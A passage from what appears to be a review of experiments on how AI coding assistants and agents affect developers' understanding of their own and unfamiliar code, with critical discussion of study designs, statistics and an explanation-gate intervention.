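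This account might be different for a larger system. Each task was a single method (a named block of code), and the researchers had already decided its name, its inputs and its place in the project. Anyone looking for a fault knew it was on the screen. In a larger system, if the university's enrolment software lets a thirty-first student into a course, the developer first has to find out which part is responsible. They may also have accepted dozens of changes since they last read any of the code. Three participants noticed little or no difference on tasks this small but expected one on bigger tasks, and one of them said, "If it scales up this changes quickly."

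Other considerations favour using the assistant. It may save hours on a larger job, and a developer at work could ask an agent to look for the fault, which the participants weren't allowed to do. The advantage of having written the code may also fade. Participants credited their memory of the original for 59% of the faults they found in handwritten code, compared with 34% in generated code. But they had written the handwritten code earlier in the same session, and after six months they would remember much less of either program.

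*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) provides some evidence on larger programs. Eighteen pairs of students in a university course had a week to build a whole application with agents, and the median application had 11,115 lines. Of the 33 students who answered a survey, 58% disagreed that they could explain any part of the code to a colleague, and 55% couldn't change it without the agent. The median student had read 30% of the generated code before committing it, and those who read more reported knowing it better.

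That is a much greater lack of understanding than the Java experiment found. But the students reported their own understanding, nobody built a comparable application by hand, and an assignment that required 100,000 lines did little to encourage careful reading. The median student spent eight hours on the assignment. Even if they had spent all eight hours reading, they would have had to read 23 lines a minute to finish an application of median length.

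### Questions about a person's own program

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026) ran a crossover experiment in which people worked on two small programs and then answered questions about them. Each participant wrote one program from scratch, such as a list of gift ideas, and changed an existing one, such as the game Snake. Participants had up to 75 minutes for each task and could use any AI tools they chose for one of the two. The study recruited 90 people in Italy, Spain and Switzerland and used data from 69 of them: 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers.

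After each task, OpenAI's o1 model read the participant's code and wrote questions about it. Most participants got six questions about where the code did something, such as calculating the total length of each game. They also got three open-ended questions about how the program worked or why they had built it that way. They had 20 minutes to answer and could look at their code but use no other help. The researchers discarded 120 of the 1,170 questions as trivial or meaningless, and marked the answers without knowing who had used AI.

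The median completeness score was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without.

The main statistical result is an odds ratio of 0.58, with an uncertainty range from 0.38 to 0.91. The odds are the number of correct answers for each wrong one, so somebody who gets 90% of questions right has odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.58 gives about 5.2 to 1, or 84% right. Averaged over everyone in the experiment, the loss was about 6 percentage points, or roughly one more wrong answer for every two people. This is only half the gap between the medians, but the test may have been too easy to show the full difference, because so many people without AI got everything right.

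The loss was clearer for the open questions (odds ratio 0.45) than for the "where" questions (0.61). This may be because people can search a file for the line that does something, but not for a reason that nobody wrote down. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. Some open questions may also be a poor test of whether people understand the code. A person who accepted the assistant's approach may have no answer to "why did you choose it?" because they never chose, but they might still be able to explain what the code does.

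The results varied a lot by task. The bachelor's students scored almost as well with AI as without it, averaging 82% and 85% respectively. Martin-Lopez and colleagues suggest that this was because many of the students had to fit their code to an existing web service, which left them few decisions to make. If so, the result supports the idea that people lose understanding mainly when an assistant makes decisions they would otherwise have made.

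The worst result came from master's students who wrote automated tests for a program that manages films. AI helped most here, raising the median completeness from 42.5 to 100. Those who used it answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93% for those who didn't. Only 12 students did this task, and all their questions were open-ended. The same students also did a repair task, with the AI and non-AI groups swapped. Based on the averages for all the master's students, the group that had AI for the tests seems to have scored only around 60% on the repair task without it, while the other group seems to have scored around 70% with it. The first group may have been weaker to begin with, which would make AI's effect on the film task look worse than it was.

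For the researchers and professional developers alone, the odds ratio was 0.55, close to that of the whole sample. But this group had only 22 people, and the uncertainty range of 0.17 to 1.79 is compatible with anything from a severe loss to a clear gain. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about experienced developers in particular.

The people who used AI also answered questions about a more complete program. Someone who can answer seven out of eight questions about a nearly finished application may know more about working software than someone who can answer every question about one that is a third finished. The first person could still have more cognitive debt under Tavantzis and colleagues' definition, because there is more for them to understand.

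### An agent against a chatbot that holds back

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students in the United States to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. The game had a five-by-five board, players placed two symbols per turn, and a player needed a full row or column to win. Half the students, chosen at random, had an AI agent that edited their files. The others had an AI chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. This second group could ask how to centre a page, but had to work out for themselves how to store the board and check for a winner.

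The students had 50 minutes and didn't know there would be a test. Afterwards, a language model wrote 12 questions about each student's own code, three of each kind. The students answered them without access to their files, though some questions included a snippet.

| Question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions, page elements or style rules are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
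| Which of these two equivalent snippets did you use? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of your code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The biggest gap is on the question that matters least for maintenance, which asked developers which of two equivalent snippets was in their file. Forgetting this does little harm, but the agent users' answers show how little attention they had paid to the code, since guessing would have got them 50%. Not knowing what a piece of code is for is more serious, because a developer could then delete a lock that prevents double bookings.

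The groups did equally well on the last question, which asks for the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves. A small pilot in *VibeJam* (2026), which describes the software they adapted for the experiment, fits the second explanation. Users, who could learn what their website did by trying it out, scored 87.5% on questions about which features it had and 62.5% on questions about which functions its code contained. Guessing would have scored 50%.

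The students then had 20 minutes to extend their own program. They had to add a way of winning by taking all four corners, colour the symbols and add a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot, so nobody could delegate the work to it. Only 16% said they had expected a task like this.

The agent users did about as well as the others. In a model that adjusted for background skill, they came out 4 percentage points ahead, with an uncertainty range from 16 points behind to 24 ahead. Two larger effects nearly cancelled out. The agent users started from a more accurate program, which raised their performance by about 18 points, but they understood it less well, which lowered their performance by about 20.

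The result reverses if the comparison holds the accuracy of the first program fixed. In the same model, agent users are then roughly 14 points behind chatbot users who started from an equally good program. This helps explain what happened, but it is a poor measure of the agent's effect on its users, because a better starting program was part of that effect. The adjusted comparison may also be unfair. Chatbot users needed skill to produce an accurate program, while agent users did well whatever their background, so a chatbot user with a good program was probably the better programmer. The researchers adjusted for skill with a 12-question multiple-choice quiz, which can't capture everything that makes someone good at programming.

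The unadjusted result is more useful for a prototype that a team means to develop further. After one small extension, the students who had used an agent were no worse off. That might not hold after ten extensions, since they would have added each new feature to code they already didn't know well.

Experienced developers, too, can be better at finishing a task than at explaining it, or the reverse. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten of them use GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar program. One passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, while another passed few and explained it well.

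### Accepting everything, or file by file

In the web game experiment, six of the agent users sometimes sent their next prompt without reviewing the agent's last change, which automatically accepted it. They scored 0.615 out of 1 on the comprehension questions. The 20 who sometimes clicked "Accept All" scored 0.664, and the seven who sometimes accepted changes file by file scored 0.777. These groups overlap because many students used more than one method.

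Students who accepted changes one file at a time showed better understanding of the code, but they had also scored higher on the background quiz (0.714, compared with 0.603 for those who let changes through automatically). The order stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for background, but they had only 27 agent users and called these analyses exploratory. A student who is curious about code may both open each file and remember what is in it. To separate the effect of reviewing from differences between students, researchers would have to tell participants how to review, much as some experiments have required participants to explain the code before they can continue.

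The prompts suggest something similar, with less of a difference in background. Nearly all the agent users pasted requirements from the task description into a prompt at least once, and they averaged 0.654. Nine students sometimes put a requirement into technical terms, for instance by specifying which page element should show the status message and where it should go. They averaged 0.743, although their background scores were almost the same. These students had made a small structural decision before the agent wrote anything, so making such decisions may help even when the agent writes the code.

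The six students who asked the agent to explain the project had the lowest average, 0.635, although their background scores were no lower than anyone else's. This is weak evidence against the view that people can skip the decisions and have an agent explain them later. But six students are very few, and they may have asked because they felt lost.

The agent users also had more code to understand. Their game logic averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot group, partly because their games did more of what the task required. Among the agent users, those with shorter code and fewer comments understood their code better.

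Students with a stronger background understood their code better in both groups. In the chatbot group, they also built more accurate programs, but this advantage disappeared in the agent group because nearly everyone's program was good. A manager or teacher who looked only at the finished websites would have had little idea who could maintain them.

### Whose code it feels like

Some researchers, including Martin-Lopez and colleagues, use "ownership" to mean the ability to answer questions about one's own code. Others use it to mean the feeling that the code is one's own. In *Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026), the same developers worked with an assistant that gave minimal help, one that made substantial suggestions and one that wrote complete code. The more the assistant contributed, the less the developers felt that the code belonged to them. They saw themselves in the code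 about equally with minimal help and with substantial suggestions, but much less when the assistant wrote everything.

Participants also felt less responsible for the code once the assistant did more than the minimum, though they felt some responsibility at all three levels of assistance. Their willingness to say how they had made the code, and to answer for it in production, stayed about the same across the levels. This should partly reassure employers, but developers who feel responsible for code can't always change it themselves. Of the students Pinto and colleagues surveyed, 17 felt responsible for the defects in their application, and six of them couldn't have changed the code without the agent.

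Feeling more ownership of code doesn't necessarily mean knowing it better. In most of the student pairs that Pinto and colleagues could compare, the partner who committed more of the work felt more strongly that the code was theirs. But those partners did not report knowing it significantly better.

### What the experiments compared

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students three short exercises in C, to do with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT users scored 89% on the exercises, compared with 69% for the web search users. But on questions about the work straight afterwards, the ChatGPT users scored 41%, compared with 53%. When the students were tested again two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%, so the gap had hardly changed.

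| Experiment | Tool | Compared with | Size of task | Participants | Code visible in the test? | Loss with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | Chat with a small model | No AI | One method | 35, mixed | Yes | 8.5 points |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | Any AI tool | No AI | Small program, up to 75 minutes | 69, mostly students | Yes | About 6 points |
| Balepur and colleagues | Agent | Chatbot with generic snippets | Small website, up to 50 minutes | 54 students | Snippets only | About 17 points |
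| Bergh and colleagues | ChatGPT | Web search | Three short exercises in 30 minutes | 55 students | No | 12 to 13 points |

The losses aren't strictly comparable, because one is a share of faults found and the others are scores on different questions. The figure for the web game is a simple average across the four kinds of question. Still, the two smaller losses come from the experiments in which people could read their code during the test. Part of the loss may be memory of the code, which a developer can partly recover by opening the file. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the agent users in the web game experiment did 23 points worse at saying what a piece of code was for even when they could see it.

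The experiments also had different control conditions. Three compared using AI with not using it, while Balepur and colleagues compared an assistant that edits the program with a chatbot that leaves its user to put the program together. Their chatbot group scored well on comprehension, so the harm in that experiment comes from some part of the difference between the two kinds of AI help, not from AI help as such.

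People who used AI also generally spent less time with their code. The ChatGPT users finished their exercises in 16 minutes on average, compared with 24 for the web search group, and the Java experiment found a similar gap. These results can't show whether people understood less because they made fewer decisions or because they spent less time on the program. Naur's anecdotes had the same weakness. If time is the cause, developers could recover much of the lost understanding by spending some of the saved minutes reading the code, but none of the four experiments set aside time for that.

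The tools were also much weaker than those developers use in late 2026. The agent in the web game experiment ran on GPT-4.1, and the Java assistant couldn't reliably write a grade calculator. A stronger agent leaves its user less to correct, which could increase the loss of understanding, but it could also make the later repair or extension easier for anyone allowed to use it. Participants couldn't use an agent for the later work in any of the main comparisons.

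None of these experiments isolated the effect of deciding a program's structure. The Java tasks came with the structure already decided, so they mainly tested what people learn by writing the lines inside it. In the other experiments, people who worked without AI, or with the restricted chatbot, did more of both the structuring and the writing. A more direct test would have some developers decide the structure before an agent wrote the code, while other developers let the agent decide everything. If the first group understood their programs as well as people who wrote every line, developers could leave most of the typing to an agent and lose very little understanding.

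## Experiments on unfamiliar codebases and libraries

Programmers often work on code that somebody else wrote. A developer who joins a university's software team might have to add a waitlist to an enrolment system of tens of thousands of lines, using libraries they have never seen. Writing the code by hand would teach them something about the system and the libraries. In one experiment, people who used an assistant learned clearly less about a new library than people who worked without one. Experiments with unfamiliar programs have found no clear difference in understanding, but they were too small to reliably detect even a fairly large loss.

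### Learning a library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Such a program can request a second record from a slow database while it waits for the first. One task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to fetch records without failing when one was missing. None of the programmers had used Trio, but all wrote Python at least once a week, and more than half had been programming for at least seven years.

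Half the participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant running GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete solution to each job. Everyone had instructions with examples, web search and up to 35 minutes, and the researchers told them all to work as fast as they could. The participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI on seven concepts from the library, such as what happens to a program when one of its simultaneous tasks fails.

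The AI users scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. (Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.) Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in a hundred (p = 0.010). The gap was about three quarters of the typical spread of scores within a group (an effect size of 0.738). If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random AI user about seven times in ten. But with 26 people in each group, the true effect size could be anywhere from about 0.2 (small) to about 1.3 (very large).

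The AI users finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.391). Every AI user completed the second job, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. In a pilot with 20 people, the assistant had clearly saved time. But several people without it had struggled with ordinary Python details, such as formatting text, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about these to the main study. Nobody removes such obstacles in advance in real work, so an assistant may save more time there than it did in the main study.

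The two groups took about equally long, so total time is a weaker explanation for the loss here than in the experiments on people's own programs. But the AI users spent less of that time writing code, and some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults. Shen and Tamkin think this is because participants without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. The median was three errors without AI and one with it. Participants could learn about Trio by fixing some of these errors. For instance, Python warns when a program calls certain functions without waiting for their results, and fixing that requires learning when to wait. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't control how many errors people ran into.

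The quiz tested knowledge that a developer could use in other programs, rather than knowledge of a particular codebase. Not learning Trio matters very little to someone who needs it for one throwaway prototype, and more to someone who will maintain a system built on it. But the maintainer would also have more than 35 minutes to learn it and a better reason to try than the participants, who received $150 however much they learned.

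The novices who did Bergh and Vassar's C exercises also remembered less if they had used ChatGPT. Right after submitting their code, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of it, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT users. Two days later, the figures were 65% and 45%. The gap in overall quiz scores hardly changed over those two days, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less during the exercises rather than forgotten faster afterwards. But Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier study of novices learning Python, in which AI improved coding performance and had no significant effect on retention, either immediately or a week later.

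### Six ways of using one assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Got the code from the assistant, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation of it together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
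| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | Asked for code and used it | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Weighting these scores by the number of people gives an average of about 51% for the AI users. Adding the 15-point gap puts the group without AI at around 66%. The 12 people in the top three patterns averaged 69%, but they were the more successful half of the AI users, and the better half of the group without AI would also have scored well above 66%. The 69% average therefore doesn't show that people who ask an assistant good questions lose no understanding.

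People also chose their own patterns, so what they already knew would affect both how they used the assistant and how they scored. A programmer who had used a similar library would know which concepts to ask about, and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway. One who was lost might have pasted error after error into the chat. The groups are also tiny. If one of the two people in the top row had scored 20 points lower, that row's average would have dropped from 86% to 76%.

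For somebody who accepts generated code, the most useful comparison is between the top row and delegation. People in both groups had the assistant write the code, but the two people in the top row then asked questions about it. They took four and a half minutes longer than the delegation group and scored 47 points higher. The extra time would be worthwhile if the questions caused the difference. However, in Balepur and colleagues' web game experiment, the six students who asked an agent to explain their project understood it least. These groups had only two and six people, who chose for themselves what to ask, so neither result is a good guide to what would happen if everybody asked.

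### A feature in someone else's application

Qiao and colleagues tested whether people learn about an existing program while they change it. Fifteen graduate students added one feature to the sports application without Copilot, then a similar one with it. Copilot cut the average time for the first part of the feature from about 21 minutes to 10.5. The students' code also passed more of the 13 automated tests, an average of 7.2 with Copilot compared with 4.2 without it.

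The students' understanding of the application did not improve. They averaged 7.86 out of 15 on the comprehension questions without Copilot and 7.27 with it. Eight scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher. If Copilot had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time (p = 0.59).

This result doesn't rule out an effect from Copilot. A rough calculation from the published averages, assuming that each student's two scores were moderately correlated, gives a plausible range from a loss of just over two points out of 15 to a gain of about one. A loss of about two points would be similar, in percentage terms, to the one Shen and Tamkin found.

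The result is even harder to interpret because the students always used Copilot second, after they had got to know the application. If this experience alone had raised their scores by one point, Copilot would have lowered them by about 1.6 points, and the experience would have offset most of that drop. Tiredness towards the end of a 110-minute session could also have lowered the scores with Copilot. If half the students had used Copilot first, these effects would have roughly cancelled out.

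The students may also have understood so little without an assistant that using one could not reduce their understanding much. After working by hand for half an hour, they earned only 52% of the points on a mostly multiple-choice test.

The experiment gives better evidence that working code is a poor measure of its author's understanding. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, but scored 5 out of 15 for comprehension. Students who completed more of the task did not reliably understand more. Ten of the 15 students said that Copilot hadn't helped them understand the application. One complained that it supplied entire functions without discussing the changes, "which made me feel out of the loop."

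Qiao and colleagues also compared the eight students who understood most in the Copilot round with the other seven. The first group moved from writing code to inspecting code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the second group. The first group also spent more of the session writing code (21% compared with 11%) and less of it looking at Copilot's responses (8% compared with 24%). Good programmers may both check their work more and understand it better, so this doesn't show that checking caused the understanding.

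An earlier study by the same group used the same application with ten undergraduates, most of whom had never used Copilot. Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, found that the students worked 35% faster and made 50% more progress with Copilot, though they again worked without it first. The researchers measured performance rather than comprehension, but in interviews the students worried that they didn't know how or why Copilot's suggestions worked. Students who took its code in smaller pieces tended to be more successful than those who accepted whole suggestions.

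### Larger programs, smaller groups

Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, gave 21 students more realistic tasks in an online shop's codebase of more than 200 files. The students first had to add customer registration, which meant changing at least five files. One group could use ChatGPT and the other only the web. Everyone then had to add a login feature of similar design without AI or web access, which tested what they had learned from the first task. After each task, they sketched how the system fitted together and answered questions about it.

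Qiao and colleagues report that the two groups understood the code about equally well. Alakmeh and colleagues argue that such averages hide large differences between developers, and they describe three types. Self-sufficient developers understood the system and made their own changes. Understanding-gated developers worked out the concepts and the plan, then relied on AI to carry out the plan. AI-steered developers were quick with AI but struggled without it and understood little.

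The understanding-gated developers are especially relevant to the argument about structuring, because they made the plan and left much of the coding to ChatGPT. They kept a conceptual understanding of the system, as one would expect if making the decisions matters more than typing the code. But the researchers derived the three types partly from questionnaires that included the comprehension questions, so the types were bound to differ somewhat in comprehension. The researchers also did not assign developers to plan or not to plan.

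The overall comparison is also weak evidence that ChatGPT did no harm. If its true effect were as large as the one Shen and Tamkin measured, an experiment with 21 people split into two groups would detect it only a little more than a third of the time.

Many of the same researchers studied ten advanced students in more detail, using a similar shop with 35,000 lines of code. Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026, *ChatGPT*) reported that three of the five students with ChatGPT completed a registration feature, compared with one of the five who had only the web. However, each group had one high, three medium and one low comprehension rating.

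Of the students with medium understanding, two of the three with ChatGPT finished, but none of the three without it did. The sample is far too small to be conclusive, but the result fits Spinellis's idea that AI removes a control gate, since ChatGPT seems to have helped people with a partial understanding finish. This is clearly useful for a prototype, but in production it means that the person who made a change may not be able to repair it.

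In the recordings, talking to ChatGPT did not always correct a student's misunderstanding. One student misunderstood how the web page was connected to the rest of the program and repeated the mistake in the prompts. ChatGPT then based its suggestions on the same mistake, and the student never finished. Another followed wrong advice about where a function belonged and spent the next hour looking for the resulting fault. But ChatGPT also helped students correct their mistakes. One student misread its advice and changed the wrong function, then worked out the mistake after ChatGPT repeated the correct advice several times.

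The fastest of the ten students had no AI and finished in 29 minutes. This student first tried out the shop's existing features, then traced which code ran when somebody registered. All five students without ChatGPT outlined the steps of their change. Of the five who had it, one wrote an outline, two asked ChatGPT for a plan and two never had a plan.

### Copilot in place of a colleague

Newcomers to a codebase often learn about it from the people they work with, and Naur thought there was no other way to acquire a program's theory. Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in a group led by Sven Apel at Saarland University, compared this kind of learning with what happens when a developer works with Copilot instead of a colleague. For *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, they had 19 developers work on the same programming task, either in pairs without AI or alone with Copilot. They divided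 what the participants said into episodes, each about one thing a participant needed to know, and recorded how each episode ended.

Successful episodes were about equally frequent in both settings. Copilot sometimes reminded developers of details they might have missed, such as the command that saves changes to a database. The pairs talked more, but some of their exchanges were distracting.

However, Welter and colleagues count an episode as successful if the developer either understands the point and can put it in their own words, or accepts it without fully understanding it, which they call trust. Their example of trust is a developer who says, "If Copilot says so, it'll be right." Two settings can therefore have similar numbers of successful episodes even if people understand less in one of them. The developers also tended to examine Copilot's suggestions less closely than a human partner's.

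The participants used a version of Copilot that ran on Codex, an early model that mainly completed code. Current assistants can explain their suggestions at length, so developers have more opportunity to learn from them. Developers could also trust current assistants more readily, since their suggestions are right more often.

### Reading, asking and writing

Shen and Tamkin found no sign that typing out an assistant's code teaches people more about it than pasting it. Nine of their AI users pasted the generated code and nine typed it out themselves. Typing took longer, but the two groups' quiz scores were not notably different. Four others, who mostly wrote their own code and asked the assistant only for clarification, did well on the quiz. This suggests that whatever people learn from writing code comes from working out what to write.

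Reading helps some people more than others, perhaps because they read for different reasons. In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, the students who understood least spent a quarter of their time looking at Copilot's responses. They may have been looking for something to paste, or rereading explanations they couldn't follow. The student who finished the shop task in 29 minutes was reading to find out what happened when a customer pressed a button. Someone reading for that purpose can tell when they have misunderstood, because the program does something they didn't expect.

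Developers seem to need some knowledge already to ask an assistant useful questions. Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants*, examined 31 studies from 2022 to 2024 and found that assistants' explanations of code were often inaccurate or unclear, and that novices struggled to write effective prompts. Current models explain code much better, but developers still have to ask the right question. One novice in Bergh and Vassar's experiment asked ChatGPT for hints instead of solutions, as many teachers would recommend. The conversation kept returning to the same points, and the student ran out of time on the second of three exercises.

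The participants who learned the most seem often to have had their own idea to check, such as a plan for the change or a guess about what caused an error. If that is what matters, a developer may not need to make every decision in a program to understand it. For instance, they could write down how they expect the waitlist to store waiting students, let an agent design it, and then look for differences. However, experienced developers can form such expectations more easily, and they would probably have understood more anyway. These experiments can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of experience, because participants chose whether to check anything.

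## Experiments with required explanation or planning

Researchers can test whether questioning generated code improves understanding by randomly assigning people to a way of working instead of letting them choose. Groups that must explain the code and groups that need not should then have roughly equal numbers of curious people, so any clear difference in understanding probably comes from the explaining.

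In one experiment, beginners who had to explain generated code before using it were much better at repairing it afterwards. Tools that show developers a program's design decisions or structure have produced smaller or less certain gains, in experiments with only 14 to 16 people each.

### Explaining code before using it

Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, asked 78 beginners to build a course scheduler. The scheduler was a web application that let students log in, browse courses and enrol, and warned them if two courses clashed. The participants were 53 university students and 25 recent graduates of coding bootcamps. All knew basic JavaScript, but none had professional experience of React, the library they had to use.

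Sankaranarayanan divided them at random into three groups of 26 and gave them up to 90 minutes:

- The hand-coding group had React's documentation and no AI.
- The unrestricted group had Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Cursor editor and could insert its code with one click.
- The gate group had the same assistant, but an "explanation gate" blocked all but the smallest pieces of generated code until the participant had explained their logic.

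A separate model, GPT-4o, scored each explanation from 1 to 5, and participants needed at least 3 to pass the gate. An explanation that clicking a button adds the course to the list would score 1, because it only describes what a user sees. To score 3, participants had to explain cause and effect, for instance that the program waits for the database to confirm an enrolment before it changes the list, so that the two always match. After a failed attempt, participants got a few guiding questions and tried again. On average, they met the gate between six and seven times and needed 2.4 attempts to pass it.

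Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI, planted a fault in each program and gave the participants 30 minutes to repair it.

| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with explanation gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional score (automated checks passed) | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Time spent building | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
| Time spent writing, reading or explaining code | 88.4 min | 18.5 min | 36.3 min |
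| Repaired the fault without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The two AI groups built programs of similar quality, but ten more people in the gate group could repair theirs, a difference of 38 percentage points (rough uncertainty range: 14 to 63). The gate group also took 16.4 minutes longer to build the program. Across 26 people, that is about seven extra hours for ten more repairs, or 43 minutes per additional repair. Few people would spend that long on a prototype they expect to delete soon, but it is well worth the time if the fault would otherwise make students lose their places.

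The comparison with the hand-coding group is less reliable. By Sankaranarayanan's measure, these participants had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out, so they probably had less code to search. Sankaranarayanan confirms that everyone in the two AI groups had a working enrolment feature before the fault was introduced, but doesn't confirm this for the hand-coding group, so some of its members may have had a different repair to make. The similar results of 18 and 16 repairs therefore don't establish that explaining generated code is as good as writing it.

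### How a course can vanish

The planted fault was in the function that enrols a student. With simplified names, the working version looks like this:

```js
const response = await fetch("/enroll");
if (response.ok) {
  showCourse();
} else {
  rollback();
}
```

The first line sends a request to the server. `await` pauses the function until the server replies, which may take a second. If the server accepted the enrolment, the page shows the course; otherwise, `rollback` undoes anything the page has already changed.

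The faulty version is shorter:

```js
const response = fetch("/enroll");
showCourse();
```

Without `await`, the function continues before the server has replied, and without the check, it shows the course whatever the reply is. On a fast connection, the server usually saves the enrolment a moment later and nobody notices. Sankaranarayanan simulated a slow network to expose the fault. A student would see the course in their list, refresh the page and find it gone, because the server hadn't saved the enrolment.

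Removing only `await` would have been easier to notice. `response` would have been a placeholder for a reply that hadn't arrived, with no `ok` value to check, so the page would have treated every enrolment as a failure. Because the check was also removed, the page treats every enrolment as a success.

The button works and the course appears, so nothing on the page shows that the fault is in this function. To find it, a developer has to know that the page and the server store separate records, that a request takes time and can fail, and which function should keep the two records in sync. The unrestricted group tended to look in the code that draws the page instead.

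The gate group had an advantage that it might not have had with another fault. The gate always included a question about how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data behind the page, and the fault was a mistake in a state update. Of those in the gate group who repaired the fault, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. Explaining the code may have taught them how their program worked, or the question may have prepared them for this particular fault. A fault in the rule for clashing timetables would have been a fairer test.

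The gate group also spent about twice as long engaging with the code as the unrestricted group. Sankaranarayanan accepts that being slowed down may have helped in itself. Another group that spent the same extra time reading the code without explaining it would have shown how much the explaining added.

Participants tried to repair a single fault immediately after building the program. A professional might notice a missing `await` with or without a gate. The participants used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, and accepted its code in pieces small enough to explain. An agent in late 2026 may change dozens of files at once, so its user would have to explain far more at a time. Outside a supervised session, users could also ask another chatbot to write the explanation, and 72% of the gate group found the gate annoying at first.

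### Subtracting people from checks

Sankaranarayanan also proposes a formula for epistemic debt, another term for cognitive debt. It subtracts a group's repair rate from its functional score:

- By hand: 65.2 − 69.2 = −4.0
- Unrestricted AI: 92.4 − 23.1 = 69.3
- AI with explanation gate: 89.1 − 61.5 = 27.6

The results are in a plausible order, but the difference between the functional score and the repair rate isn't meaningful because they measure different things. The functional score is the average percentage of checks that a group's programs passed, and the repair rate is the percentage of people who fixed one fault in 30 minutes.

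If the fault had been so easy that everyone repaired it, the unrestricted group's debt would have fallen from 69.3 to −7.6 and the hand-coding group's from −4.0 to −34.8, although nobody would have understood their program any better.

The formula also lowers the debt when a program is worse. The gate group has 41.7 points less debt than the unrestricted group, but 3.3 of those points come from its programs passing fewer checks. The problem is worse for individuals, whose repair rate can only be 0 or 100. One participant who coded by hand passed 72% of the checks, made the repair in just under 12 minutes, and has a debt of −28. Another, in the gate group, passed 90%, made the repair in 13.5 minutes, and has a debt of −10. The second participant has more debt despite building a much better program and repairing it almost as quickly.

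Cognitive debt also depends on how much understanding the work needs. A functional score doesn't capture that, so the formula can't measure the debt. The repair rates are more informative on their own.

### Puzzles, predictions and guided questions

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, tested seven ways of making beginners engage with generated code. The students had to do one of the following:

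- type the code out themselves
- put its scrambled lines in order
- find errors that the AI had planted
- turn an outline into code
- answer questions about the code
- predict the values it would produce
- say what each step should do before seeing the code for it, a technique called Lead-and-Reveal

In the first experiment, 82 students practised with one of these techniques or simply received the code with an explanation. They then wrote two similar programs without AI. The Lead-and-Reveal group averaged 58.3, compared with 31.5 for the group that simply received the code. But each group had only 10 or 11 people, and individual scores varied so much that even this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.058, with a stricter threshold than usual because there were seven comparisons).

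In the second experiment, 42 students each tried ordinary generated code and improved versions of two techniques, Lead-and-Reveal and predicting values. They averaged 55.0 on the later tasks after Lead-and-Reveal, 57.6 after ordinary code and 64.3 after predicting values. Again, the differences could be due to chance. The prediction exercise now also made students explain blocks of code, much as Sankaranarayanan's gate did. It took 21 minutes, compared with 8 for ordinary code, but the extra time did not reliably improve their results.

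The findings may differ because the researchers tested different things. Sankaranarayanan's participants repaired the program they had just explained, while Kazemitabaar and colleagues' students had to apply what they had learned to new code. Explaining code may help people understand that code without making them noticeably better programmers. That would still be useful to somebody who has to maintain one system.

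Kazemitabaar and colleagues report that students judged their own ability more accurately after Lead-and-Reveal. The correlation between confidence and performance was 0.26, compared with 0.16 after ordinary code. Both correlations are weak, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Asking the developer to decide

An explanation gate makes developers study decisions the assistant has already made, whereas Aporia, an experimental code editor extension, has them make decisions before the agent writes any code. For the enrolment feature, one question might be whether a tutor should be able to enrol a student. The developer can read arguments for "yes" and "no", look at the relevant code and then answer. Aporia keeps the answers in an editable list called the Decision Bank and writes tests for each one. When the developer is ready, an agent builds the feature to fit the answers.

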